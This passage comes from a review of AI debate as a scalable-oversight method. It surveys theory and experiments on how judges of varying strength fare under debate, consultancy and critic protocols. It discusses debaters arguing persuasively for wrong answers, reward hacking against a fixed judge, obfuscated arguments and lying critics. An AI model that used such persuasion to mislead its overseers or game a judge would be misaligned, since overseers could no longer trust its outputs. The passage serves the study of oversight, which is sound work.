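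An opponent may not be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with the same kind of efficiency for a single prover. The later section on cooperative protocols covers formal results for systems that work together.

None of these changes removes the need for a good judge. The proofs assume that human judgement on the smallest questions is correct. If people are consistently wrong about those questions, the estimator learns to predict the wrong judgement and the prover learns to satisfy it, so the error carries through to the final verdict. The UK institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires good human input in addition to debate. It also requires a solution to obfuscated arguments and assurance that training explores the debaters' possible strategies well enough.

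### Yudkowsky and Irving on how far research can get

Irving told 80,000 Hours that there is no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that current methods would work for systems far more capable than people. He still thinks research can determine which methods would work, and in 2026 he co-founded the organisation Resolution to do that research.

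Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, is more pessimistic. He and Irving debated for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, and gustaf (2026) transcribed the debate in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky opened by saying he expects superalignment, the alignment of AI systems much more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

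Yudkowsky's statement is about institutions, so a proof that some protocol works would not refute it unless developers also adopted that protocol and ran it properly. Irving shares part of this concern. In his interview he said that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and that laboratories racing one another would find it hard to switch. He wants governments to press for a slowdown, partly to allow time for such methods.

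Irving also doubts that a better judge would be enough. He argues that a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. Similarly, training long enough against any fixed judge leads to reward hacking. A stronger judge overlooks fewer mistakes, but the model can still learn which mistakes the judge overlooks.

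He is cautious about current experiments for a different reason. People can argue for hours, over dozens or hundreds of exchanges, but models become much less accurate after a few turns. Debates this short may end before obfuscated arguments can decide the outcome. If so, good results in these experiments are weak evidence of how the protocol would perform with much stronger debaters.

### Two predictions about judge strength

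The theory leads to predictions that researchers can test on present models. If both debaters play optimally, the verdict depends only on the last step, so the judge's accuracy in a debate equals its accuracy on such steps. The following invented figures compare that accuracy with the judge's unaided accuracy on the whole question.

| Judge | Whole question, unaided | Last step of a debate | Protocol gain |
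|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
| Intermediate | 55% | 90% | 35 points |
| As able as the debaters | 96% | 97% | 1 point |

The first prediction is that protocols fail below a minimum level of judging ability. A very weak judge cannot settle even the small claim left at the end of a debate, so narrowing the dispute achieves almost nothing. A judge misled by persuasive arguments could do worse than it would with no debate. Up to that minimum, improving the judge makes the protocol more valuable, so the two are complements.

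The second prediction is that the gain from debate fades once the judge is as able as the debaters. Irving and colleagues did not state this, but it follows from their comparison with Go, in which only someone about as strong as the champion can assess the champion's move without seeing the game played out. In the table, debate removes more than three quarters of the intermediate judge's errors but only a quarter of the strongest judge's, so the gain fades on every scale, and a better protocol and a stronger judge have become substitutes. An equally able judge could still benefit if it had less time than the debaters.

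The second prediction applies to visible-problem tasks. On a hidden-text task, a judge who reasons as well as the debaters still has not read the text, so the gain from debate should persist.

Because the gain from a better protocol first rises and then falls as the judge gets stronger, an experiment with only two judges can easily mislead. The gain would appear to grow with the judge's ability if both judges were weak, and to shrink if both were strong. Either result would fit the theory. Finding where the gain peaks would require a series of judges, from well below the debaters' ability up to their level.

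## Judges who cannot see the source text

In a paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Khan and colleagues tested four language models of different ability as judges, none of which could see the story in question. The stronger judges gained more from debate than the weaker ones, but using a stronger judge made almost no difference in consultancy.

### A task the judge could not solve alone

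Each question in QuALITY comes with four possible answers. Khan and colleagues kept the correct one and the wrong one that had most tempted earlier readers. To ensure a clear right answer, they used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. They also required that fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds to look at the story had answered correctly, so that a judge would find the answer hard to guess.

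Debates ran for three rounds. Each debater had instructions to open with some context for a reader who did not know the story, attack the opponent's argument in the second round, and defend its own in the third. GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's most capable model, wrote 16 drafts of every argument. A second copy, which had not read the story, read each draft next to a stock reply from the opponent. The draft that made this copy most confident in the debater's answer went into the transcript. The researchers chose the consultant's arguments the same way, and GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant.

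The researchers also had to stop debaters from giving up. Developers had trained these models to be honest, so a model defending the wrong answer would sometimes admit that the answer was wrong. Such an admission raises the judge's accuracy but would not help with a model that kept lying. They therefore adjusted the instructions to make debaters win more often, whichever answer they defended, rather than to make judges more accurate.

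With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the main results were as follows.

| What the judge received | Accuracy | Gain over unaided judge | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | | 0% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 6 points | 13% |
| Debate | 76% | 28 points | 63% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 44.5 points | 100% |

Debate raised the judge's accuracy by 22 points over consultancy, eliminating almost half of its errors. The judge was still much less accurate than when it had the full story.

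### Which judges gained from debate

Khan and colleagues compared judges on 400 questions, giving each judge the same transcripts. Every judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Accuracy in debate rose clearly as judges became more capable. It also rose when judges worked unaided or could read the full story, but hardly rose in consultancy.

A stronger judge therefore clearly raised accuracy under debate but had close to zero effect under consultancy, so a better protocol and a stronger judge are complements. The choice of scale makes little difference to this result. The judges scored about the same with consultancy, so the one that gained the most percentage points from debate also removed the largest share of its errors and gained the most in log-odds.

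Debate's advantage in performance gap recovered also grew with the judge's capability, while the share of the gap that consultancy recovered fell. On a smaller set of 47 questions, debate helped GPT-4-Turbo a great deal, helped Claude 2.1 only slightly, and had no clear benefit for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

If a judge asks a consultant for contrary evidence and gets none, it cannot tell whether the consultant is hiding something or there is nothing to find, however well it reasons. In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing passage. The judge then has to weigh two conflicting sets of quotations, and more capable models do this better.

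GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weak judge, also had the strongest tendency to prefer an answer because of its position. This pulled its accuracy towards 50% under every protocol, including debate, once the researchers swapped the answers. Its accuracy also fell when debates went beyond two rounds, so the three-round design put it at some disadvantage.

The researchers also measured the difference between judges by having three of them decide the same debates between debaters of unequal strength. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that went to the stronger debater, averaged over both ways of assigning the answers to the debaters.

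| Stronger debater against weaker debater | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, revised after the best of 16 critiques, against GPT-3.5-Turbo, single draft | 70.5% | 78.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 drafts, against GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 8 | 69.6% | 74.7% | 81.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 drafts, against GPT-3.5-Turbo, single draft | 64.3% | 72.8% | 77.4% |

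In all three matches, the strongest judge distinguished most sharply between the debaters. These figures measure a judge's sensitivity to the quality of an argument, not its ability to find the truth. However, Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was also the most accurate judge at every level of debating skill.

Having GPT-4-Turbo judge each transcript several times and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy by about four points in debate and lowered it slightly in consultancy. But human judges in the same study reached 78% accuracy with consultancy, compared with 54% for GPT-4-Turbo, so consultancy does not keep every judge's accuracy near chance.

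### Arguments selected to suit the strongest judge

GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments and was also one of the judges. Every judge therefore read arguments that had already persuaded GPT-4-Turbo, which probably exaggerates the interaction.

In debate, a judge is more accurate when the same model also selects the drafts. When Khan and colleagues instead selected drafts with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, GPT-4-Turbo became a less accurate judge. In consultancy, using the same model for both roles probably lowers accuracy, because the selected arguments suit the judge's particular weaknesses. GPT-4-Turbo thus had an advantage in debate and a handicap in consultancy that the other judges did not share to the same degree, and both widen the gap between its two scores.

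One of the tournament's 40 matches allows a rough check, because GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 each submitted a single draft, with no selection among arguments. The GPT-4-Turbo debater won 58.2% of the verdicts when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 57.8% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, and 60.7% when Claude 2.1 judged. The strongest judge's verdicts were no longer sharper than the others'. These two debaters were closer in skill than the pairs in the table, so one match is not enough to determine how much of the pattern came from selection. A cleaner experiment would select the arguments separately for each judge.

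All four judges also date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models. The theory predicts that, above some minimum ability, debate helps more as the judge gets stronger. The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo are what we would expect from judges near that minimum, and they give little information about much stronger judges.

### More persuasive debaters

Accuracy also depended on how strong the debaters were, which is separate from both the protocol and the judge. Khan and colleagues measured debater strength by persuasiveness, or how often a debater wins when it defends each of the two answers in turn. Measuring persuasiveness does not require knowing which answer is correct, so developers could use it on questions that nobody can answer.

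They made 20 debaters from four models by varying the number of drafts and adding critiques, and entered them in a tournament on 291 questions. From the results they calculated Elo ratings, which come from chess. The expected win rate of a debater with rating E₁ against one with rating E₂ is

Expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

When both models chose from 16 drafts, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 across the model judges and GPT-3.5-Turbo had −60. The rating formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of debates between them.

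The researchers then gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When a model debates a copy of itself, both sides have the same general skill, so their ratings differ only by the advantage of being right. If that advantage is 200 points, the rating formula predicts that the correct side wins 76% of the time, so the judge's accuracy is also 76%.

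When each model debated itself on 400 new questions, accuracy rose with persuasiveness for all three judges tested, including the two that had played no part in selecting the arguments.

In consultancy, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. The consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest this is because the models were already good at defending correct answers, so selection had more room to improve their defence of wrong ones.

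*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later reported a similar contrast for models trained to debate. Even with the study's strongest version of consultancy, judges did not become more accurate as the models became more skilled.

The rules of debate do not guarantee that persuasion favours the truth. If choosing among drafts had helped both sides equally, accuracy would have stayed the same. On these stories, the more persuasive debaters quoted longer passages and had more genuine quotations, and a correct answer presumably has more genuine passages to support it. A subject with less quotable evidence might not give the honest side this advantage. Choosing from 32 drafts was also no better than choosing from 16.

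How much a protocol raises accuracy therefore depends on how well the debaters and consultants argue. Weaker debaters would lower the judge's accuracy in debate, and weaker consultants would raise it in consultancy. Both changes would shrink the 22-point difference between the two protocols.

### A small public replication

Fleming repeated the experiment in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, using the original researchers' published code. GPT-4-Turbo filled every role and wrote a single draft of each argument. The run covered 40 questions, took about four hours and cost around $60.

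| What the judge received | Khan and colleagues, best of 16 drafts | Fleming, single draft |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 40% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 65% |
| Debate | 76% | 82.5% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 85% |

The consultancy figure of 65% is the average of 97.5% when the consultant defended the correct answer and 32.5% when it defended the wrong one. Fleming lists the average as 57.5%, which does not match those two results.

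In the replication, debate raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 42.5 points over judging unaided. With 40 questions, the 95% margin of error on that gain is about 19 points either way, so the replication confirms that debate helped considerably. Debate's lead over consultancy is less secure, at 17.5 points with a margin of about 14. The difference between 76% and 82.5% is well within chance, so the replication cannot show that extra drafts are unnecessary. It also tested only one judge, so it provides no evidence about whether stronger judges gain more.

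### How much the baseline explains

Debate's 22-point lead is over assigned consultancy, a weak baseline. GPT-4-Turbo chose the right answer 92.5% of the time when it had the full story, so a judge in open consultancy who always believed it would be right about as often, far above debate's 76%. The lead is therefore evidence of how debate compares with a deliberately unreliable adviser. It does not show that debate would improve on an ordinary assistant that is usually honest.

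Double consultancy is a fairer comparison with debate. It keeps the unreliable advisers, but the judge reads one arguing for each answer, and neither replies to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that double consultancy closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Most of debate's advantage in that study therefore came from having an advocate for each answer, and rebuttals added comparatively little.

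### Finding evidence or judging arguments

Khan and colleagues found that model judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. This fits the suspicion that debate helps mainly by finding the right passages, and the arguments may even have made the judges less accurate.

Finding evidence helps a judge who cannot read everything, but quotations cannot be the only reason debate did better than consultancy, since the consultant supplied them too. The judge's ability also matters, because weaker models gained less from the same quotations.

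Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on a trusted way to check the evidence. Without one, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. Arguments about mathematics or physics would need other kinds of checks, such as simulators or experimental data.

### A gap in information rather than ability

GPT-4-Turbo was both judge and debater in the main experiment, so the two differed only in whether they had read the story.

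Before settling on the stories, Khan and colleagues tried debate on tasks without hidden text, and it did not help. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than simpler ways of prompting the model on nine of ten sets of questions. When they gave a weaker judge, Claude 2, arguments from GPT-4 debaters on general-knowledge questions, the judge did no better than when it answered alone.

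The researchers suspected that the weaker judge was not good enough at weighing arguments. The debaters also struggled with mathematics questions, where a wrong answer is hard to defend convincingly, and they often conceded. On graduate-level science questions that GPT-4 usually got wrong, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to argue well for either answer. The researchers spent only a few weeks on these trials and did not train any debaters, so the failures are weak evidence against debate in general. They do mean that debate was already known to have a better chance on the stories.

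In later programming experiments, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges did better on one set of tasks when they saw only the stronger models' answers than when they also read a debate about them. Elasky and colleagues, also on programming problems, found that debate's lead over consultancy shrank with a stronger judge, the reverse of the pattern in the story experiments. The stronger judge scored 0.113 macro-F1 higher with consultancy and about the same with debate, which cut debate's lead from 0.140 to 0.033. Seeing the program lets a stronger judge find mistakes that the consultant does not mention, but judges in the story experiments could not look up the missing passage.

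## Judges who see the whole problem

When the judge can see the whole problem, debaters can't supply a missing passage, so debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether it does in a 2024 NeurIPS paper. They used nine tasks and four judges of different strength, so their results also show how the gain from debate varies with the judge's strength.

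### Nine tasks and four judges

| Type of task | Sources of the questions |
|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY (stories), BoolQ (Wikipedia articles), and GPQA (very hard science questions) with an expert's explanation that only the debaters can read |
| Visible problem | MMLU (school and college subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), PrOntoQA (formal logic), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and GPQA without the explanation |
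| Images | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures, which the judge also sees) |

Every question had two possible answers. For multiple-choice datasets, the researchers generally kept the correct answer and a random wrong one. For the mathematics problems, a model wrote 32 short programs per problem, and the researchers kept one with the right result and one with a wrong result. For the logic problems, they made the wrong answer by negating the statements in a correct chain of reasoning, so that "is" became "is not".

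An unaided judge on the multiple-choice tasks saw the whole problem and also had an easier choice, because a random wrong answer is often easier to reject than the tempting ones in Khan and colleagues' story experiments.

Gemini Pro 1.5, then one of Google's strongest models, played every debater and consultant in the main experiment. Debates lasted three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. Each debater wrote four drafts of every argument, and Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive. The judges were the small open model Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Of these, only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images, so it was the only judge for the image task.

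### Reading the article beat every protocol

On the hidden-text tasks, all four judges were most accurate when they read the article themselves. Even Gemma 7B, a weak judge, was more accurate with the article than with a debate about it between two strong models. A laboratory that can show its judge the source has little reason to use a debate instead, unless the source is too long for the judge to read.

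When the judges could not read the article, the three stronger ones did better with debate than with consultancy or on their own, while Gemma 7B did no better with debate than on its own. The results for stories therefore extend to encyclopedia articles and science explanations, including the finding that a judge needs some minimum ability to benefit from debate.

Gemini Pro 1.5 gained from these debates even though it was judging copies of itself. This fits the theory's prediction for hidden-text tasks.

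### Visible problems, judge by judge

On tasks where the judge could see the whole problem, debate again led to higher accuracy than assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they compared debate with a judge working alone.

| Judge | Debate compared with the unaided judge, hidden text | Debate compared with the unaided judge, visible problem |
|---|---|---|
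| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

The p-value for GPT-3.5 means that, if debate had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 3.7% of the time. On the image task, Gemini Pro 1.5 did worst with consultancy, and its accuracy with debate did not differ significantly from its unaided accuracy (p = 0.11).

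The researchers thought Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. They also set aside Gemini Pro 1.5, because a judge as strong as the debaters does not represent scalable oversight. From the two judges in between, they concluded that debate had a small benefit or none.

A judge who knows something about the subject can sometimes see through a bad argument without an opponent's help. In one consultation, the question was when an AI system first beat a professional at Go, and the consultant had to argue for 1996. The judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, asked for the names of the program and the player. The consultant named a program, Handtalk, but no player, and said records from the period were hard to find. The judge noticed the evasion and chose the other answer, 2016.

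### Where the strongest judge went wrong

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, could see the whole problem but gave the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge did not act on it. The protocol had already brought out the decisive point, so a correct verdict required a judge able to use it.

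The 12 errors on TruthfulQA had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that supported its answer. In two, the honest debater argued badly, and in another two the judge overlooked part of the question. In one, the judge made a logical mistake, and in the last, the question needed outside information that nobody could check. A stronger judge would probably help with the logical mistake and the overlooked details. The other remedies are to word ambiguous questions better and to use a protocol that can supply missing information.

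### A gain that rises and then falls

Debate lowered accuracy for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, raised it for GPT-3.5, made no clear difference for the second-strongest judge, and lowered it for the strongest, Gemini Pro 1.5. This resembles the rise and fall that the theory predicts for visible problems. The protocol and the judge look like complements between Gemma 7B and GPT-3.5, where a loss turns into a gain, and like substitutes between GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.5, where the gain turns back into a loss. Both comparisons hold on every scale, because a gain and a loss always have opposite signs.

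However, the theory does not predict that debate will make the most able judges less accurate. If the debaters play optimally, the gain for a judge as able as they are should shrink towards zero but not fall below it. A real debate gives such a judge a persuasive case for a wrong answer that it might have rejected on its own.

Four judges are too few to establish a rise and fall, for several reasons.

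- GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were about equally good judges, so the experiment covered roughly three levels of strength.
- The only significant gain was GPT-3.5's. If debate had no effect on any of the four judges and the comparisons were independent, at least one p-value of 0.037 or lower would still turn up about 14% of the time.
- Gemini Pro 1.5 was both the strongest judge and the same model as the debaters. An equally strong judge from another company would show which of the two caused the loss.
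- Gemma 7B may have struggled with the format as well as the reasoning. In a side test with much longer prompts, it failed to give usable answers to debates on three of the tasks.

The averages also combine five kinds of problem. A judge could be far behind the debaters in mathematics but close to them in general knowledge, so its place on the curve would depend on the task.

### When the stronger model chooses its answer

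In the debates described so far, the experimenters assigned each debater an answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues also introduced open debate, in which one debater, called the protagonist, defends the answer the model would choose, and the other opposes it. They took the results for open debate from the existing debates by identifying the debater whose assigned answer matched the model's own choice. They then compared open debate with open consultancy.

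The model chose correctly on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of visible-problem questions and 71% of image questions. In open consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant's choice was right or wrong, so it scored well when the consultant was right and badly when the consultant was wrong. In open debate, the judge followed the protagonist less often. Its accuracy fell somewhat when the protagonist was right, but it became much better at rejecting the protagonist's wrong choices.

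The overall effect of open debate depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 84% of the time, right choices outnumber wrong ones by 5.25 to 1, so open debate has to raise the judge's accuracy on wrong choices by 5.25 percentage points to offset each point lost on right ones. The required gain is 7.3 points if the model is right 88% of the time, and 2.4 points if it is right 71% of the time.

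This arithmetic helps explain why open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate on the hidden-text tasks. On the visible-problem and image tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well under both protocols. The weaker judges were less accurate with open debate on the visible-problem tasks.

As models improve, overall accuracy will increasingly favour consultancy over open debate. If a model chooses the right answer 98% of the time, open debate would have to raise accuracy by 49 points when the model chooses wrongly to offset each point lost when it chooses correctly. For training, however, open debate's higher accuracy on wrong choices may matter more than some loss of overall accuracy.

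The figures for wrong choices come from unusually hard questions, the ones that Gemini Pro 1.5 itself got wrong. Kenton and colleagues think this is why judges did worse when a consultant had chosen a wrong answer than when the experimenters had assigned it one.

They suggested letting both debaters choose freely, so that the two could agree when the protagonist was right. This might still protect against wrong choices while reducing the harm done when the choice is right.

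### Persuasive debaters and mathematics problems

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts about stories. Kenton and colleagues looked for the same effect with five debaters. Four were the models they used as judges, each writing a single draft, and the fifth was Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing from four drafts. The debaters wrote only opening arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged them.

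All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. On the hidden-text tasks, stronger debaters also led to higher accuracy. On the visible-problem tasks, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy changed little. A judge who can see the problem depends less on what the debaters say. In the main experiment, cutting the number of drafts from four to one did not substantially reduce accuracy. Changing the number of rounds, the speaking order or the judge's instructions did not improve it consistently.

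Another team obtained similar results in 2024 on 100 GSM8K problems. For each problem, the researchers generated a wrong answer and a false proof. Four judges, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, read one-round debates among seven models. Debate did only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the unaided judge. More persuasive debaters did not lead to more accurate verdicts.

The judges also seemed to favour debaters from related models. GPT-3.5 Turbo most often chose the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and Llama 2 7B most often chose the larger Llama 2 model. Replacing a judge with a stronger one from another family could therefore change which arguments succeed, regardless of any difference in reasoning ability.

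Mathematics may be a poor test of debate when only the final answer counts. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe trial debates in which models reached correct answers through illogical steps. They suspected that the models had memorised the answers, but the same thing happened with olympiad problems from the previous few months. If a critic finds a false step in such a solution, the objection is valid, but a judge who rejects the answer because of it is wrong. The paper proposes grading each part of the solution instead, so that a valid objection counts in the verdict.

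Kenton and colleagues raised a related difficulty in 2026. A judge who spots a flaw but must rule on the final answer may need to solve the whole problem independently, which is much harder than checking one step.

### Tests with trained judges and newer models

The losses in the 2024 study may have occurred partly because the judges had no practice at judging debates. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* tests this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible of nine wrong answers to set against the correct one. The researchers trained each judge on debates covering 500 questions. As a baseline, they trained a copy of the model on the same questions without the debates, so both judges had practice with the subject matter.

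| Judge | No debate | Debate between copies of the judge's model | Debate between GPT-4o debaters, best of four drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 69.75% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 77.65% | 79.75% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 82.85% | |

With GPT-4o debaters, GPT-3.5 gained 6 points as a judge and GPT-4o mini gained 6.75, a difference too small to show whether the stronger judge benefited more. Both gains show that debate can help a weaker judge that sees the whole problem by more than Kenton and colleagues found in 2024, at least after the judge is trained on debates. Without that training, GPT-3.5 did not beat the baseline with any of the debaters.

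The results for equally able debaters are harder to reconcile with the 2024 study. GPT-4o mini gained 4.65 points from debates between copies of its own base model, and GPT-4o gained about 3, which was not statistically significant. Neither lost accuracy, whereas Gemini Pro 1.5 did in the 2024 study. The loss at the top of the range may therefore be specific to untrained judges rather than general to judges as able as the debaters.

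Carro and colleagues tested newer models without training them on debates. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, arguing over true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 points |
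| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 points |

Only the changes for Gemma-3-4B and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell to about chance, which is strong evidence that debate can harm a weak judge. Two other small open models also lost accuracy, though not significantly.

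Carro and colleagues see the same rise and fall as in the 2024 study, and suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have lost accuracy because it was too close to the debaters in ability. GPT-5.2's result makes this explanation doubtful. GPT-5.2 is newer and generally more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, so it should be closer to Claude Opus 4.5 in ability, yet it gained accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 comes from the same company as the debater, so a shared weakness could also explain its loss. The judges' high starting accuracy also left little room for improvement. Carro and colleagues call their interpretation tentative because they did not vary the gap in ability between judge and debater while keeping everything else the same.

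Debate may help human judges even when the debaters are much more capable than they are. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read debates between AI systems.

The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues comes closer to the experiment that Carro and colleagues lacked, because it varied the strength of a single judge model. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the mathematics problems alone. During training, adding a rebuttal after the critique made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable, so the extra round partly substituted for a stronger judge. The rebuttal didn't help the ordinary judge, whose verdicts stayed reliable without it.

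Elasky and colleagues' experiments on programming and logic problems suggest why a judge's general ability predicts the gain so poorly. Debate helped in three of their five pairings of debater and judge, but not in those with the least capable judges. The gain depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones on that task, and on whether the judge checked the critic's objections. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 benefited when it judged Claude Opus 4.6 on logic puzzles. The two are successive versions of one model, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved 61% of the puzzles alone and Claude Opus 4.5 only 29%.

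## Judges helped by a single independent critic

Most of the debates described so far required one speaker to defend a wrong answer. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested proposer-critic debate, which has no such rule. One model solves the problem and defends its solution. A copy of the same model then reads the solution, says whether it agrees, and explains why. The instructions describe a collaborative review in which both speakers win if the solution is right and the critic agrees with it. This makes the critic more of a second checker than an opponent.

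They compared this with open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic. They also ran two shorter versions, one in which the judge saw only the solution and one in which it also saw the critic's opening statement.

### Gains in three pairings out of five

The experiment used 976 competitive programming problems with hidden tests from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. The researchers could grade both kinds of task automatically, so they could check each of the judge's verdicts.

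The table gives debate's gain over open consultancy in points (one point is 0.01 macro-F1). The last column gives the percentage of all verdicts in which the judge approved a wrong solution.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater and judge | Gain from debate (95% interval) | Wrong solutions approved, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 74%, 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 16.0% → 8.7% |
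| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 13.3% → 14.9% |

The gain in the first row falls to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. The experiment could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points in the last two rows.

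In the three pairings that gained, debate helped mainly by making judges approve fewer wrong solutions. Qwen3.5-35B approved about 61% of the wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate. Claude Opus 4.5 approved about 70% of the wrong puzzle solutions after consultancy and 47% after debate. The rate at which these judges rejected correct solutions changed by less than two percentage points.

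On the puzzles, when Claude Opus 4.5 as judge saw only the solution, 21.0% of its verdicts were rejections of correct work. Adding the proposer's explanation cut that to 2.5%, because the explanation helped the judge recognise a correct rule, but it also raised approvals of wrong solutions from 16.0% to 27.7%. Adding a critic reduced wrong approvals to 18.5% without bringing back the mistaken rejections.

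Debate also gives the judge more text and uses more computation, which alone might explain the gain. Elasky and colleagues tested this on the programming problems by running consultancy with two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. Macro-F1 for Qwen3.5-35B rose from 0.695 to 0.717, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). For Qwen3-4B it fell from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003). Adding a second consultant therefore did not reproduce the gain seen with a critic. The researchers did not repeat this test on the puzzles.

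A single critique is also cheap. Judging solutions to roughly 980 programming problems with Qwen3.5-35B cost about $16 without a critique and $21 with the critic's opening statement, compared with $35 for consultancy and $58 for the full debate. These figures exclude the cost of writing the solutions. The later rebuttals hardly changed the scores.

### A critic who is better than the judge

Models are often better at checking a solution than at producing one, and this was true of the debater in all five pairings. It solved 60 to 74% of the problems but was right 76 to 91% of the time when it checked solutions. This advantage can't explain why only some pairings gained, since the two that gained nothing had it too.

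Elasky and colleagues found that the difference between the critic's score and the judge's was a better predictor. They treated the critic's "agree" or "disagree" as a verdict and compared the critic's macro-F1 with the judge's when the judge saw only the solution. The figures below are derived from their published results.

| Judge | Critic's own verdicts | Judge, solution only | Judge, after debate |
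|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

In the first three rows, the critic was 12 to 20 points more accurate than the judge working from the solution alone, and debate brought the judge to within about three points of the critic. In the last two rows, the critic was no more accurate than the judge. The gpt-oss critic was about six points less accurate than its judge, so a judge that copied it would have lost accuracy.

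The table also shows that a judge that simply copied its critic would have scored almost as well as the three successful judges, so those judges may have been doing little more than copying. Copying would be harmless in this experiment because nobody had instructed or trained the critics to mislead. It would be dangerous with a critic that might lie, and scalable oversight has to work with such critics.

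### A judge who checks what the critic says

For this reason, Elasky and colleagues add a second condition for a gain, which is that the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In one example, a programming problem asks for a tree with n points and subtree sizes that add up to s. A tree is a set of points branching out from a root, and a point's subtree is that point plus everything that branches from it.

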